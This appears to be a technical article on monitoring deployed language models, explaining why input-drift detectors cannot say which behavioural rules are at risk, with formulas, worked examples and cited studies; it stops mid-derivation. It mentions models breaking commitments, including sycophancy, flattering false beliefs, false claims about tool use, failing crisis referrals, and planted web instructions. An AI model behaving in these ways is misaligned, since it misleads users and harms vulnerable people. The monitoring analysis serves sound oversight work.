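# Detecting which behavioural commitments of a deployed language model are at risk when its inputs drift

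## What behavioural commitments are and how a model's inputs change after release

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies run such models as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents, and write rules for how each one should behave, such as refusing to help with violence or keeping to the subject of the product. Before release, they test whether the model follows these rules. After release, people send it requests that differ from the test requests, and the mix keeps changing. A model can therefore follow a rule reliably in testing and break it a few months later, even though nobody has changed the model. Software can detect that the inputs have changed, but working out which rules the change puts at risk is a separate problem.

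OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) gives a public example of commitments that may weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions and to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. The company wrote that these safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the safety training may degrade in longer ones. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

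The rule and the model stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the input changes. OpenAI also wrote that as ChatGPT spread, people had begun to bring it deeply personal decisions as well as searches, code and drafts. It gave no figure for how often the safeguards failed, and it did not claim that conversations were getting longer on average. If they were getting longer, failures would have become more common without any change to the model.

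OpenAI has since worked on the weakness. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026 it was still shipping such fixes, including those described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026), which concerns risk that emerges gradually through subtle or evolving cues.

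### Where commitments are written down

A behavioural commitment is a single stated rule or intended behaviour of a deployed model, specific enough that someone can judge whether a response follows it. "Be honest" does not qualify, because two careful people could disagree about whether the same reply is honest. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) offers a usable test for the wording of a rule. Except in borderline cases, a reader should be able to answer a realistic prompt in a way that a second reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule.

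The Model Spec is OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. OpenAI released the current version on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and built it around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commitments are in the clauses under these values, which are too broad to be commitments themselves. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) identified 225 separate clauses in an earlier version for a test suite.

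Other developers, including Microsoft and Anthropic, have their own documents. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Grading a reply against a description of good character takes more interpretation than grading it against rules.

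Operators, the businesses that build products on someone else's model, add commitments in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. OpenAI calls an operator's version a developer message. Guo and Wolfe's test suite includes an invented product, HaikuBot, whose operator tells it to always answer with only a single haiku. Real system prompts contain rules about refunds, competitors or medical advice, and an outsider may never see them.

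Usage policies resemble behavioural commitments, but they mostly set rules for people. OpenAI's policies, for example, describe how customers should use its products. A line in a usage policy becomes a behavioural commitment only if the developer intends the model to act on it, for instance by refusing a forbidden request.

Whether a commitment applies can depend on the conversation. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions at five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule from inside a conversation. Even an implicit request can override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version. Anyone who counts broken commitments has to read the whole input first, because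 a swear word that violates the guideline in one conversation can be appropriate in another.

### The situation and the behaviour

Every commitment has two parts, the situations in which it applies and the behaviour it requires there. Here are three rules taken apart, two that OpenAI wrote for its own models and the one for the invented HaikuBot:

| Commitment | Situation | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|
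| Crisis referral in ChatGPT, from OpenAI | A user expresses suicidal intent | Direct the user to professional help |
| HaikuBot's format rule, from Guo and Wolfe | Every reply, whatever the user asks for | Output one haiku and nothing else |
| Side-effects rule in the October 2026 Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz | The model takes actions, even in what looks like a simulation or a test, without explicit instructions to the contrary | Treat the side effects of those actions as real |

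The split matters because a model can fail to recognise the situation or fail to carry out the behaviour. HaikuBot's situation is always present, so recognising it is trivial and the behaviour is the difficult part. In Guo and Wolfe's test prompt, the user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, which directly conflicts with the rule. If every user wanted exactly one haiku, a model that ignored the operator's instruction would still look compliant.

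The hard part of crisis referral is often recognising the crisis. OpenAI gave the example of someone who says excitedly that they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep and can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief. Because a model that misses the danger won't make the required referral, a search for violations has to include conversations in which the model didn't react as though a rule applied.

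If a chatbot can only produce text, the side-effects rule has no practical effect until an operator connects the model to email or a file system.

### Input drift, model change and concept drift

Input drift is a change after release in the distribution of requests and contexts that a model receives, while the model stays the same. Contexts are everything the model reads before it answers, including earlier messages, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, uses the older name, data drift, and describes an assistant in a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. A user might ask it for a diagnosis instead. If such requests went from rare to daily, the assistant would have to apply its commitment to stay within scope every day, though testing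 may barely have exercised it.

When OpenAI explained why its models do not fully match the Spec, it gave two good reasons to expect problems on unfamiliar inputs. First, real usage includes many rare contexts that appear only at scale, and no training process covers them all. Second, a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, which may lead it to behave differently in a new situation.

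Model change is a change in the weights, the system prompt or the serving set-up, and it can alter behaviour on identical inputs. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of models against their developers' published rules, reports that the update increased sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, contrary to OpenAI's own specification. OpenAI attributed the problem to how it had weighted feedback signals. This was a large and visible failure of a behavioural commitment, but it is not an example of input drift because the new version of the model caused it.

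Less famous model changes are frequent, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show. In January 2026 the company rewrote the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality. The same month it mistakenly lowered a thinking-time setting for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which it restored on 4 February. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week of deployment because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Users sending worse requests could have produced a similar rise, but OpenAI knew it had just changed the model. An operator who rents a model may not know when it has changed, and Zhou warns that a provider's update can alter behaviour with no visible change in the operator's own code.

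Replaying a stored set of old prompts helps distinguish input drift from a change to the model. A model change may alter the answers to those prompts beyond the usual random variation in wording, while input drift does not.

Concept drift is a change in the right answer itself. For example, in a version of the Spec quoted by Ahmed and colleagues, OpenAI told models to keep most refusals to about a sentence, with a brief apology and a brief statement of inability. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced that style with "safe completion", under which the model helps as far as it safely can, perhaps with a partial or high-level answer. A curt refusal that had been right in the spring was now doubtful, even with the same request and the same model. OpenAI updated the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so such changes are routine. They also make it harder to compare models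 over time. On Guo and Wolfe's tests, GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases and the later GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent, but Guo and Wolfe attribute some of the improvement to rules that had changed since the older models' training.

A single event can combine these types. When an operator connects a new tool, the system prompt changes to list it, which is a model change. From then on, the tool's results appear in the model's context, which is input drift.

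### Where input drift comes from

Most input drift has ordinary causes, such as the arrival of new users. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API in April 2025 and opened it to paying ChatGPT users a month later, so a model already popular with developers also began to receive requests for help with letters and recipes. Inputs also change with the seasons. Students ask for different things before exams than during the holidays, and tax questions increase around filing deadlines. An election or an epidemic can bring many questions about events that took place after the model's training ended.

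New tools change what a model reads as well as what it can do. A chatbot that gains a web browser starts reading pages written by strangers, some of whom may have planted instructions in them. Memory features also change the model's inputs by bringing material from past chats into new ones. The October 2026 Spec has new sections on how a model should use such context.

Conversations can also grow longer, as in OpenAI's post. This changes the input even when the latest request is identical, because the model also reads what came before. The 2025 Spec explains that when a ChatGPT conversation exceeds what the model can process, the system truncates it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not be aware of this. By the three-hundredth message, a disclosure in the first could be missing from the model's input. OpenAI attributed its weaker safeguards in long conversations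 to the safety training and did not cite truncation. Either mechanism would affect commitments that depend on something the user mentioned early on, but might not affect a formatting rule.

### Violation rates, slices and reference samples

The violation rate of a commitment is the share of responses, over a given distribution of inputs, that break it. The rate depends on both the model and the inputs, so a rate measured on one set of inputs may not hold for another. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Spec on 87 percent of Guo and Wolfe's 596 test prompts, an overall violation rate of 13 percent. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often each kind of request occurs in real use. The prompts are short conversations about simple, everyday scenarios. Longer conversations were planned but not yet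 added as of March 2026, so the scores provide little evidence about the weakness described in OpenAI's post.

A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as a topic, a language or a conversation length. Slices show how a violation rate can move while the model stands still. Take some invented numbers. A model breaks a commitment in 0.1 percent of short conversations and 2 percent of long ones, and long conversations make up 5 percent of traffic. The overall rate is then

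0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.2%.

If long conversations grow to 25 percent of traffic, it becomes

0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 2% ≈ 0.6%.

Violations have roughly tripled. The same shift would not change the violation rate of a commitment that the model breaks equally often in short and long conversations.

Detecting the shift requires a reference sample of inputs, usually from testing or early deployment, to compare with later ones. If the reference sample contains only short chats, the change will be obvious when many long ones arrive. But comparing inputs doesn't reveal which rules the model breaks more often in long conversations.

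An operator in this position knows that this month's traffic no longer resembles the reference sample. There may be dozens or hundreds of commitments to consider. Most are probably fine, but a few may have become much less reliable. Finding out for certain means collecting new responses and judging them one commitment at a time, which costs money and takes time, and the model keeps answering users in the meantime. The operator therefore needs to decide which commitments to check first.

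## How drift detectors work and why their alarm names no commitment

A drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference sample and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Nobody has to read or grade the model's replies, so an operator can run a detector on all of the traffic. But because the detector uses only the inputs, its alarm does not identify which commitment is at risk.

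### From prompts to an alarm

Statistical tests compare numbers, so a detector first turns each prompt into numbers. It usually does this with an embedding model, which maps a text to a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The choice of what to embed limits what the detector can pick up. If an operator embeds only the user's latest message, conversations can grow from ten messages to three hundred with little effect on the embeddings.

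Next the operator freezes the reference sample. If the reference were updated along with the traffic, the detector would miss a slow drift, because each week's inputs look much like those of the week before.

From then on, the detector takes a window of recent inputs, perhaps the last few hundred, and computes a statistic, a single number that grows as the window and the reference sample diverge. It raises an alarm when this number crosses a threshold. Even two samples from identical traffic differ slightly by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than the values chance usually produces. A permutation test finds that level by pooling both samples, splitting the pool at random many times and recomputing the statistic for each split. If the real value exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

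Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, built a detector for the output of safety classifiers, which score prompts by how harmful they look. The first 100 or 200 scores in a stream served as the reference sample, and the window held the same number of recent scores. Leong recorded the statistic's highest value in each of 50 streams of ordinary prompts and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. After 500 harmless prompts, the test streams switched to jailbreaks, paraphrased harmful requests or other unusual text. The detector raised an alarm in all 800 streams. In 86.8 percent of cases, the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream without a switch triggered none. With a window of 100, these alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

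Those results are good for detecting that scores have moved, but Leong warns that they measure a constructed change in scores and not a loss of accuracy, since most of the new prompts were harmful and the old ones were not. When the harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent, and the remedy was to recalibrate the threshold on representative traffic. Testing every new window also adds chances of a false alarm, which need a separate correction.

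### Measuring the difference between two samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic works on one number per prompt, such as Leong's harm scores. For any value z, let F_ref(z) be the share of reference scores at or below z, and F_new(z) the same share in the recent window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_new(z) − F_ref(z)|

If 90 percent of the reference scores lie below 0.1 but only 70 percent of the recent ones do, D is at least 0.2. D responds to any change in the position, spread or shape of the score distribution. It has no sign, so a move towards harmless prompts can give the same value as a move towards harmful ones. To apply D to an embedding, an operator can test each dimension separately and require stronger evidence from each test. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed when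 there is no drift. With 32 dimensions and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, in at least one dimension.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, handles all the dimensions at once. It relies on a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is close to 1 for neighbouring prompts and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how near counts as near. The squared MMD then compares similarity within the samples with similarity between them:

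MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different reference prompts, and y and y′ are two different recent ones. Without drift, a recent prompt resembles the reference prompts about as much as the reference prompts resemble each other, so the terms roughly cancel. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each sample but only 0.4 between them, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

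*Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of MMD. Each function in a large family of smooth functions is averaged over both populations, and the MMD is the largest difference between the two averages. A violation rate is also the average of a function over inputs, but the commitment fixes that function in advance. MMD uses whichever function best separates old prompts from new, and that function may have nothing to do with the model's mistakes.

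A classifier two-sample test hands the comparison to machine learning. In the version that Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed, the operator labels every reference prompt 0 and every recent prompt 1, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a held-out set. A classifier learns to predict the label on the training set. The statistic is its accuracy on the n held-out prompts:

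t = (number of held-out prompts classified correctly) / n

Without drift, no classifier can do better than guessing, so the classifier's accuracy t on n held-out prompts approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 held-out prompts, an accuracy above about 52.6 percent counts as drift at the 5 percent level. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's text trials, a small neural network reliably distinguished machine-learning papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning, with about 200 held-out examples.

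The classifier also gives each prompt a probability of being recent. An operator can sort the traffic by this probability and read the prompts most typical of the change. This helps describe the drift, but a prompt can be very typical of the change and still be safe.

### Unusual inputs and unusual populations

All of these tests compare populations. Other methods score one input at a time and flag those that look unlike the reference data. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, it is

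perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

A model that assigns each next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses perplexity to estimate how surprising new prompts are under the old distribution.

Mahalanobis distance works on embeddings. If e(x) is the embedding of an input, μ the average reference embedding and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the reference embeddings spread, then

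d²(x) = (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ).

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where the reference prompts barely vary. If the reference data fall into known classes, the method uses the distance to the nearest class average.

These scores can miss a large drift. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) explains why, using events in a particle collider. An event can look ordinary and still belong to an anomalous population, because too many events like it have occurred. Conversely, a single extreme event need not be part of any wider change. Likewise, if emotional-support conversations grow from 2 to 22 percent of a chatbot's traffic, each one may closely resemble conversations in the reference sample, and a test of single inputs would pass them all. A lone message in a language absent from the reference sample would set off the test even if the traffic had not drifted.

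Detectors can be unreliable even when judging whether a single input comes from a new distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, scoring 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier's training had never required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Its distances could therefore show whether an input produced unusual features, but not whether the input came from a new distribution.

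### Early attempts to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones

Harmless alarms have been a problem for as long as the standard pipeline has existed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of compressing images and testing them for drift, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers added noise, rotated images, removed members of one class and inserted adversarial examples, varying how many images they altered and how many the detector received. The image classifier's output probabilities were the best representation overall. Given 1,000 images, a detector that ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability caught 70 percent of the shifts, while a classifier trained to separate old images from new caught 51 percent.

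Some of the alarms were correct but had no practical importance. In one data set of photographed objects, Rabanser and colleagues used views from one half of a full rotation as the reference and the other half as the new data. The detector registered the difference, but the image classifier's accuracy did not fall. Researchers had also assumed that the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, were random samples of the same data. The detector found a shift between them: the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

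Rabanser and colleagues proposed a heuristic for separating malignant shifts from benign ones. They train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new, then obtain correct labels for the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the deployed model does badly on those inputs, they treat the shift as malignant. In their experiments, this needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there were samples, though they acknowledged that having an outside source of correct labels is a strong assumption.

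For a language model, the equivalent is to grade replies to the prompts most typical of the new inputs. The detector does not identify which commitment to grade against, so the grader must choose one first. Rabanser and colleagues did not face this choice because an image classifier can make only one kind of mistake, assigning the wrong label.

### One alarm for every commitment

The limitation does not depend on the choice of statistic. Let P be the distribution of inputs in the reference period and Q the recent distribution. For a commitment c, let v_c(x) be the chance that the model breaks c when it receives input x. This is a chance because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Under input drift the model and the rule stay the same, so v_c stays the same too. The violation rate is the average of v_c over the traffic:

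r_c(P) = average of v_c(x) for x drawn from P

and r_c(Q) is the same average over Q. A drift detector computes some function of samples from P and Q. Nothing in that calculation depends on c, so its result is the same whatever v_c is.

Let A be the set of inputs that are more common under Q than under P. Suppose a model always breaks one commitment on inputs in A and never elsewhere, always breaks a second on inputs outside A and never inside it, and breaks a third equally often on every input. When the traffic drifts from P to Q, the violation rate rises for the first commitment, falls by the same amount for the second, and stays the same for the third. The detector produces only one output for this drift, so no further processing of that output can sort the commitments into safe and endangered.

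A drift does limit how much any violation rate can change. The change is

r_c(Q) − r_c(P) = Σ v_c(x) × [Q(x) − P(x)], summed over all inputs x.

Because v_c(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when v_c is 1 wherever Q exceeds P and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then the total variation distance, the share of the traffic that would have to move to turn P into Q. The largest possible fall has the same size, so

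|r_c(Q) − r_c(P)| ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this bound for accuracy in *When to Trust a PFN* that is looser by a factor of two. The factor is unnecessary because when some inputs become a larger share of the total, the others' share falls by the same amount.

The bound is the same for every commitment, and for most it is far too loose to be useful. A total variation distance of 0.20 allows a violation rate to rise by 20 percentage points, even if it started below 1 percent. A tighter bound multiplies the distance by the range of v_c, its highest value minus its lowest. This bound differs between commitments, but only because it requires knowing something about v_c, which can only be learned from the model's replies.

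Experiments also show that detectors raise alarms when a shift does little or no harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on 14 shifts, using models that predict one column of a table from the others. They classed seven shifts as benign because accuracy either rose, or fell by less than about 4.8 points. On one of these, in a data set about people's incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet detectors based on MMD and Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm every time. The MMD detector did the same on five of the seven benign shifts. It did well on the harmful shifts largely because it nearly always raised an alarm.

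Nguyen and colleagues' own detector briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its predictions on the new data while staying accurate on a small labelled set from the reference period. How well the retrained model does both indicates whether the new data are a problem. The detector gave the best balance of any method they tried, though it still raised an alarm almost every time on a benign shift in bank-marketing data. They used tabular data, which are very different from conversations, and considered only overall accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the corresponding criticism that earlier shift detectors do not consider how much a shift affects the model's performance.

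Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, distinguishes input drift from concept drift, in which the correct answers change. In Oda's tests, a detector that used only the inputs found input drift after 1,000 samples but missed every case of concept drift. When only the inputs have drifted, Oda recommends keeping the deployed model, since it is as accurate on each input as before. That is sensible advice on whether to retrain a predictor, but it would be risky as a rule for commitments, because a change in the mix of inputs can raise a commitment's violation rate by itself.

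### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot's traffic consists of three slices. Over a few months coding shrinks from 70 to 50 percent of requests, and emotional support grows from 2 to 22 percent. The total variation distance between the old and new slice shares is 0.20. The operator cares about three commitments, and the invented violation rates inside each slice stay constant:

| Slice | Share before | Share after | False claims about tool use | Flattery of false beliefs | Wrong reply language |
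|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 50% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| General | 28% | 28% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Emotional support | 2% | 22% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.1% |
| **Overall rate before** | | | 0.73% | 0.36% | 0.1% |
| **Overall rate after** | | | 0.55% | 1.12% | 0.1% |

For flattery after the drift, the overall rate is 0.50 × 0.2% + 0.28 × 0.5% + 0.22 × 4% = 1.12%. Out of 100,000 responses, the number that flatter a false belief roughly triples from 360 to 1,120, while the number with false claims about tool use falls from 730 to 550. Violations of the third commitment do not change. The detector's alarm does not distinguish between these three effects. An operator who checked tool use, perhaps because coding was still the largest slice, would find that violations had fallen.

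So far the rates inside the slices have not moved. If they also change, the total splits into two parts. Write p_s and q_s for the share of slice s before and after, and v_s and v′_s for its violation rate before and after. The overall rate goes from Σ p_s v_s to Σ q_s v′_s. Adding and subtracting Σ q_s v_s gives

change = Σ (q_s − p_s) × v_s + Σ q_s × (v′_s − v_s).

The first sum is the mix effect, which comes from slices growing or shrinking. The second is the within-slice effect, which comes from rates changing inside slices. If flattery in emotional support rises from 4 to 6 percent, the overall rate is 1.56 percent, 1.20 points higher than before the drift. The mix effect accounts for 0.76 points of that rise, and the within-slice effect accounts for 0.22 × 2 = 0.44 points.

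The split depends partly on which shares are used to weight the within-slice effect. Using the old shares gives a within-slice effect of 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 points and assigns the remaining 1.16 to the mix. The total is the same, but an operator who tracks these figures from month to month should use the same method each time.

The rate inside a slice can rise even when the model has not changed, because a slice contains many different inputs and their proportions can shift. Suppose the model flatters users in 3 percent of short support conversations and 9 percent of long ones. If the share of long conversations grows from one in six to half, the rate for the slice rises from 4 percent to 6 percent. With separate slices for short and long conversations, the whole increase would be a mix effect. Under pure input drift, v_c(x) is fixed for each input, so there is always some finer division that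 makes the whole increase a mix effect.

With four slices, the total variation distance is still 0.20 whether long conversations remain one sixth of the support traffic or become half of it. But flattery rises by 0.76 points in the first case and 1.20 in the second.

An operator with graded replies from the reference period could have predicted part of this. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that nobody can determine a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs without assumptions about the kind of shift. Under one common assumption, covariate shift, the correct label for each input keeps the same probabilities and every new input could also have occurred in the reference data. It is then enough to reweight the old results. For commitments the corresponding formula is

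r_c(Q) = average over P of [Q(x)/P(x)] × v_c(x).

Input drift satisfies the first part of the assumption by definition. In the example, each graded support conversation from the reference period would count 0.22/0.02 = 11 times, and each coding conversation about 0.7 times. The estimate for flattery would be about 1.12 percent, so the operator would know which commitment to worry about.

The estimate would rest on little data. A reference sample of 10,000 graded replies would contain about 200 support conversations, of which about eight would contain flattery. The estimated rate of 4 percent would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Weights based on slice shares would also not correct for any shift towards long conversations within the slice, and no weighting can help with inputs that the reference sample lacks. Oda's detector has a separate output, "incomparable", for samples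 that barely overlap.

The heuristic of Rabanser and colleagues would work fairly well here. A classifier given only each conversation's slice would assign a support conversation a 92 percent chance of being recent and a coding conversation 42 percent. Grading 200 recent support conversations would turn up about eight cases of flattery and probably no false claims about tool use. But grading them against all 225 clauses that Guo and Wolfe counted in the Model Spec would take 45,000 judgements. If many prompts in a new language had arrived in the same month, the classifier would have assigned those an even higher chance of being recent, and the graders might have read few support conversations.

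### Small drifts into dangerous slices

Harm can also rise without an alarm. For example, a model committed to referring users in crisis to professional help might fail to do so in 10 percent of very long crisis conversations and nowhere else. If such conversations grow from 0.05 to 0.5 percent of traffic, the violation rate rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05 percent, or from 50 to 500 missed referrals per million conversations. The total variation distance between the old and new traffic is only 0.0045, so a drift detector can miss the change.

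A classifier two-sample test would need a very large sample to detect this drift reliably. With samples of equal size, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + TV/2. In the earlier example that is 60 percent, and by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for statistical power, about 150 held-out inputs give an 80 percent chance of detection. For the crisis conversations the best possible accuracy is 50.2 percent, and the same chance of detection requires roughly 300,000 inputs. Someone who knew to look for crisis conversations could instead count them, and would find about five in 10,000 conversations before the drift and 50 after it.

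MMD has a similar weakness. Dorigo shows that when a new component makes up a share ε of the data, the squared MMD is proportional to ε². If the share falls 40-fold, from 20 percent to 0.5 percent, the squared MMD falls 1,600-fold.

Measured detection rates fit this pattern. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10 percent of the images, their best method detected the shift 54 percent of the time with 1,000 images and 66 percent with 10,000. In a simulation by Leong, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector with a window of 100 needed about 20 percent of traffic to shift before it reached an 80 percent detection rate. Methods that accumulate weak evidence over longer periods detected a shift in 4 percent of traffic in the same simulation, but even that is eight times the final share of the crisis conversations. A lower threshold would catch more small drifts but also raise more false alarms, which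 were already common on varied traffic.

### Whether a better embedding would help

One objection is that these failures come from crude representations. A detector might react only to the changes that matter if its embedding captured the intent and emotional state behind a prompt.

Better embeddings improve detection, but they cannot add information about how the model replies. An embedding that puts crisis conversations far from everything else would make a small increase in them easier to find, and one that ignores harmless variation in wording would reduce false alarms. But an embedding is calculated from the input, so it can only preserve or discard information about the input. The total variation distance between two sets of embeddings is therefore never larger than the distance between the inputs themselves. The argument about commitments already assumes that the detector knows P and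 Q perfectly, so a better embedding does not change its conclusion.

No single embedding suits every kind of drift, either. Li and colleagues found that the 32 feature directions most useful for detecting one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others. They also concluded that larger models and more training data do not remove the underlying mismatch. Their experiments concern single images, but the same problem arises with conversations, because whether a conversation is short or long is essential for crisis referral but irrelevant to the language of the reply.

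The argument does not apply to a representation that estimates v_c(x) itself. Suppose an operator trains a small model on graded replies to predict, from the input alone, how likely the chatbot is to flatter a false belief. If the predictions are accurate, their average over the traffic is the violation rate, which in the worked example would rise from 0.36 to 1.12 percent. The operator should compare the averages rather than run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the predictions, because that test would also raise an alarm if violations became rarer.

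This approach needs a separate predictor for each commitment, trained on graded violations of that commitment. If support conversations make up 2 percent of the reference sample, the predictor for flattery will have trained on very few examples of the inputs that later matter most.

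## Whether the size of a drift predicts broken commitments

A drift's size limits how far any violation rate can rise, but the limit is usually too loose to rule out much. Size could still be a useful rule of thumb if larger drifts tended to raise violation rates more. An operator could then ignore small drifts and grade replies only after large ones, though they would still have to work out which commitment to grade first.

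### Drift and reply quality in real traffic

The largest test of this idea drew on WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, from people who got free access in return for sharing what they typed. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat to build LENS, a set of 192 pairs of prompt samples, with one sample in each pair for training a model and the other for testing it. The test prompts came from a later period in 64 pairs, from a different group of users (defined by how early they had joined and how much they wrote) in 56, and from a different region, such as Paris instead of Tokyo, in 72.

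For each pair of samples, the researchers compared two copies of the same open model, both fine-tuned to imitate the replies of OpenAI's models. One copy was trained on the old sample and the other on prompts of the same kind as the new sample. Each copy answered 100 of the new prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers used three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and 81 fine-tuned copies in total.

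The main drift measure was MAUVE, which sorts the embedded prompts into clusters and compares how the two samples are distributed across them. Scores range from near 0 (barely any overlap) to near 1 (almost complete overlap). Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| New prompts come from | Average MAUVE | Old-prompt model loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
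| A different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| A different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

On average, the old-prompt model lost 73 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum present this loss rate as a drop in performance, but it does not measure how far quality fell, since a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin. The figure shows that a model trained on the new prompts would have done better. It does not show that any model got worse when its inputs changed, because GPT-4o never compared a model's replies to new prompts with its replies to old ones.

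For later periods, drift and losses both grew as the gap between training and testing widened. Seegmiller and Preum found that the two also often went together across user groups and regions, but they give no correlation coefficient for time, user group or region. Their clearest example is a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California. MAUVE was 0.54, far above the regional average, and the model lost 77 percent of its comparisons instead of the usual 88.

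But 0.54 is also the average score for later periods, where the models lost only 44 percent. Inputs from different user groups drifted least, yet the losses there were almost the highest. An operator who knew only that this month's MAUVE score was about 0.6 could not tell which of these situations they were in.

Some of the difference comes from the study's design. For the test on the eighth period, Seegmiller and Preum trained the newer model on a random sample from all eight periods, so only about one in eight of its training prompts came from the period it was tested on. The rest came from earlier periods, many of which the older model had also trained on. The comparisons across user groups and regions had no such overlap.

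There was also little variation for drift to predict. Loss rates for later periods had a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what chance alone produces with 100 comparisons. Win rates of 1 or 2 percent are also surprisingly low for two copies of one model that differ only in whose prompts they trained on. Comparing two models trained on separate random samples would have been a good check on the procedure, because each should beat the other about equally often, but the published tables give only drift scores for random samples, not loss rates.

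### The same amount of drift in different directions

Nguyen and colleagues, who study models that predict one column of a table, tried to separate the size of a shift from the harm it does. They made two changes of matching size to an artificial two-dimensional data set. Rotating the boundary between the classes lowered the model's accuracy, while sliding the inputs along the boundary did not. Their detector did not flag a small harmless slide but did flag larger ones.

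They also used Waterbirds, an image set in which a bird's background usually matches its kind, and gradually increased the share of birds on the wrong background. The shift became easier to detect as accuracy fell, so within this one kind of shift, size was a good guide to the loss of accuracy.

For violation rates, simple arithmetic gives the same result. Suppose a share ε of the traffic starts to come from a new source R, and the rest still follows the old distribution P. The violation rate of commitment c then changes by

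ε × [r_c(R) − r_c(P)].

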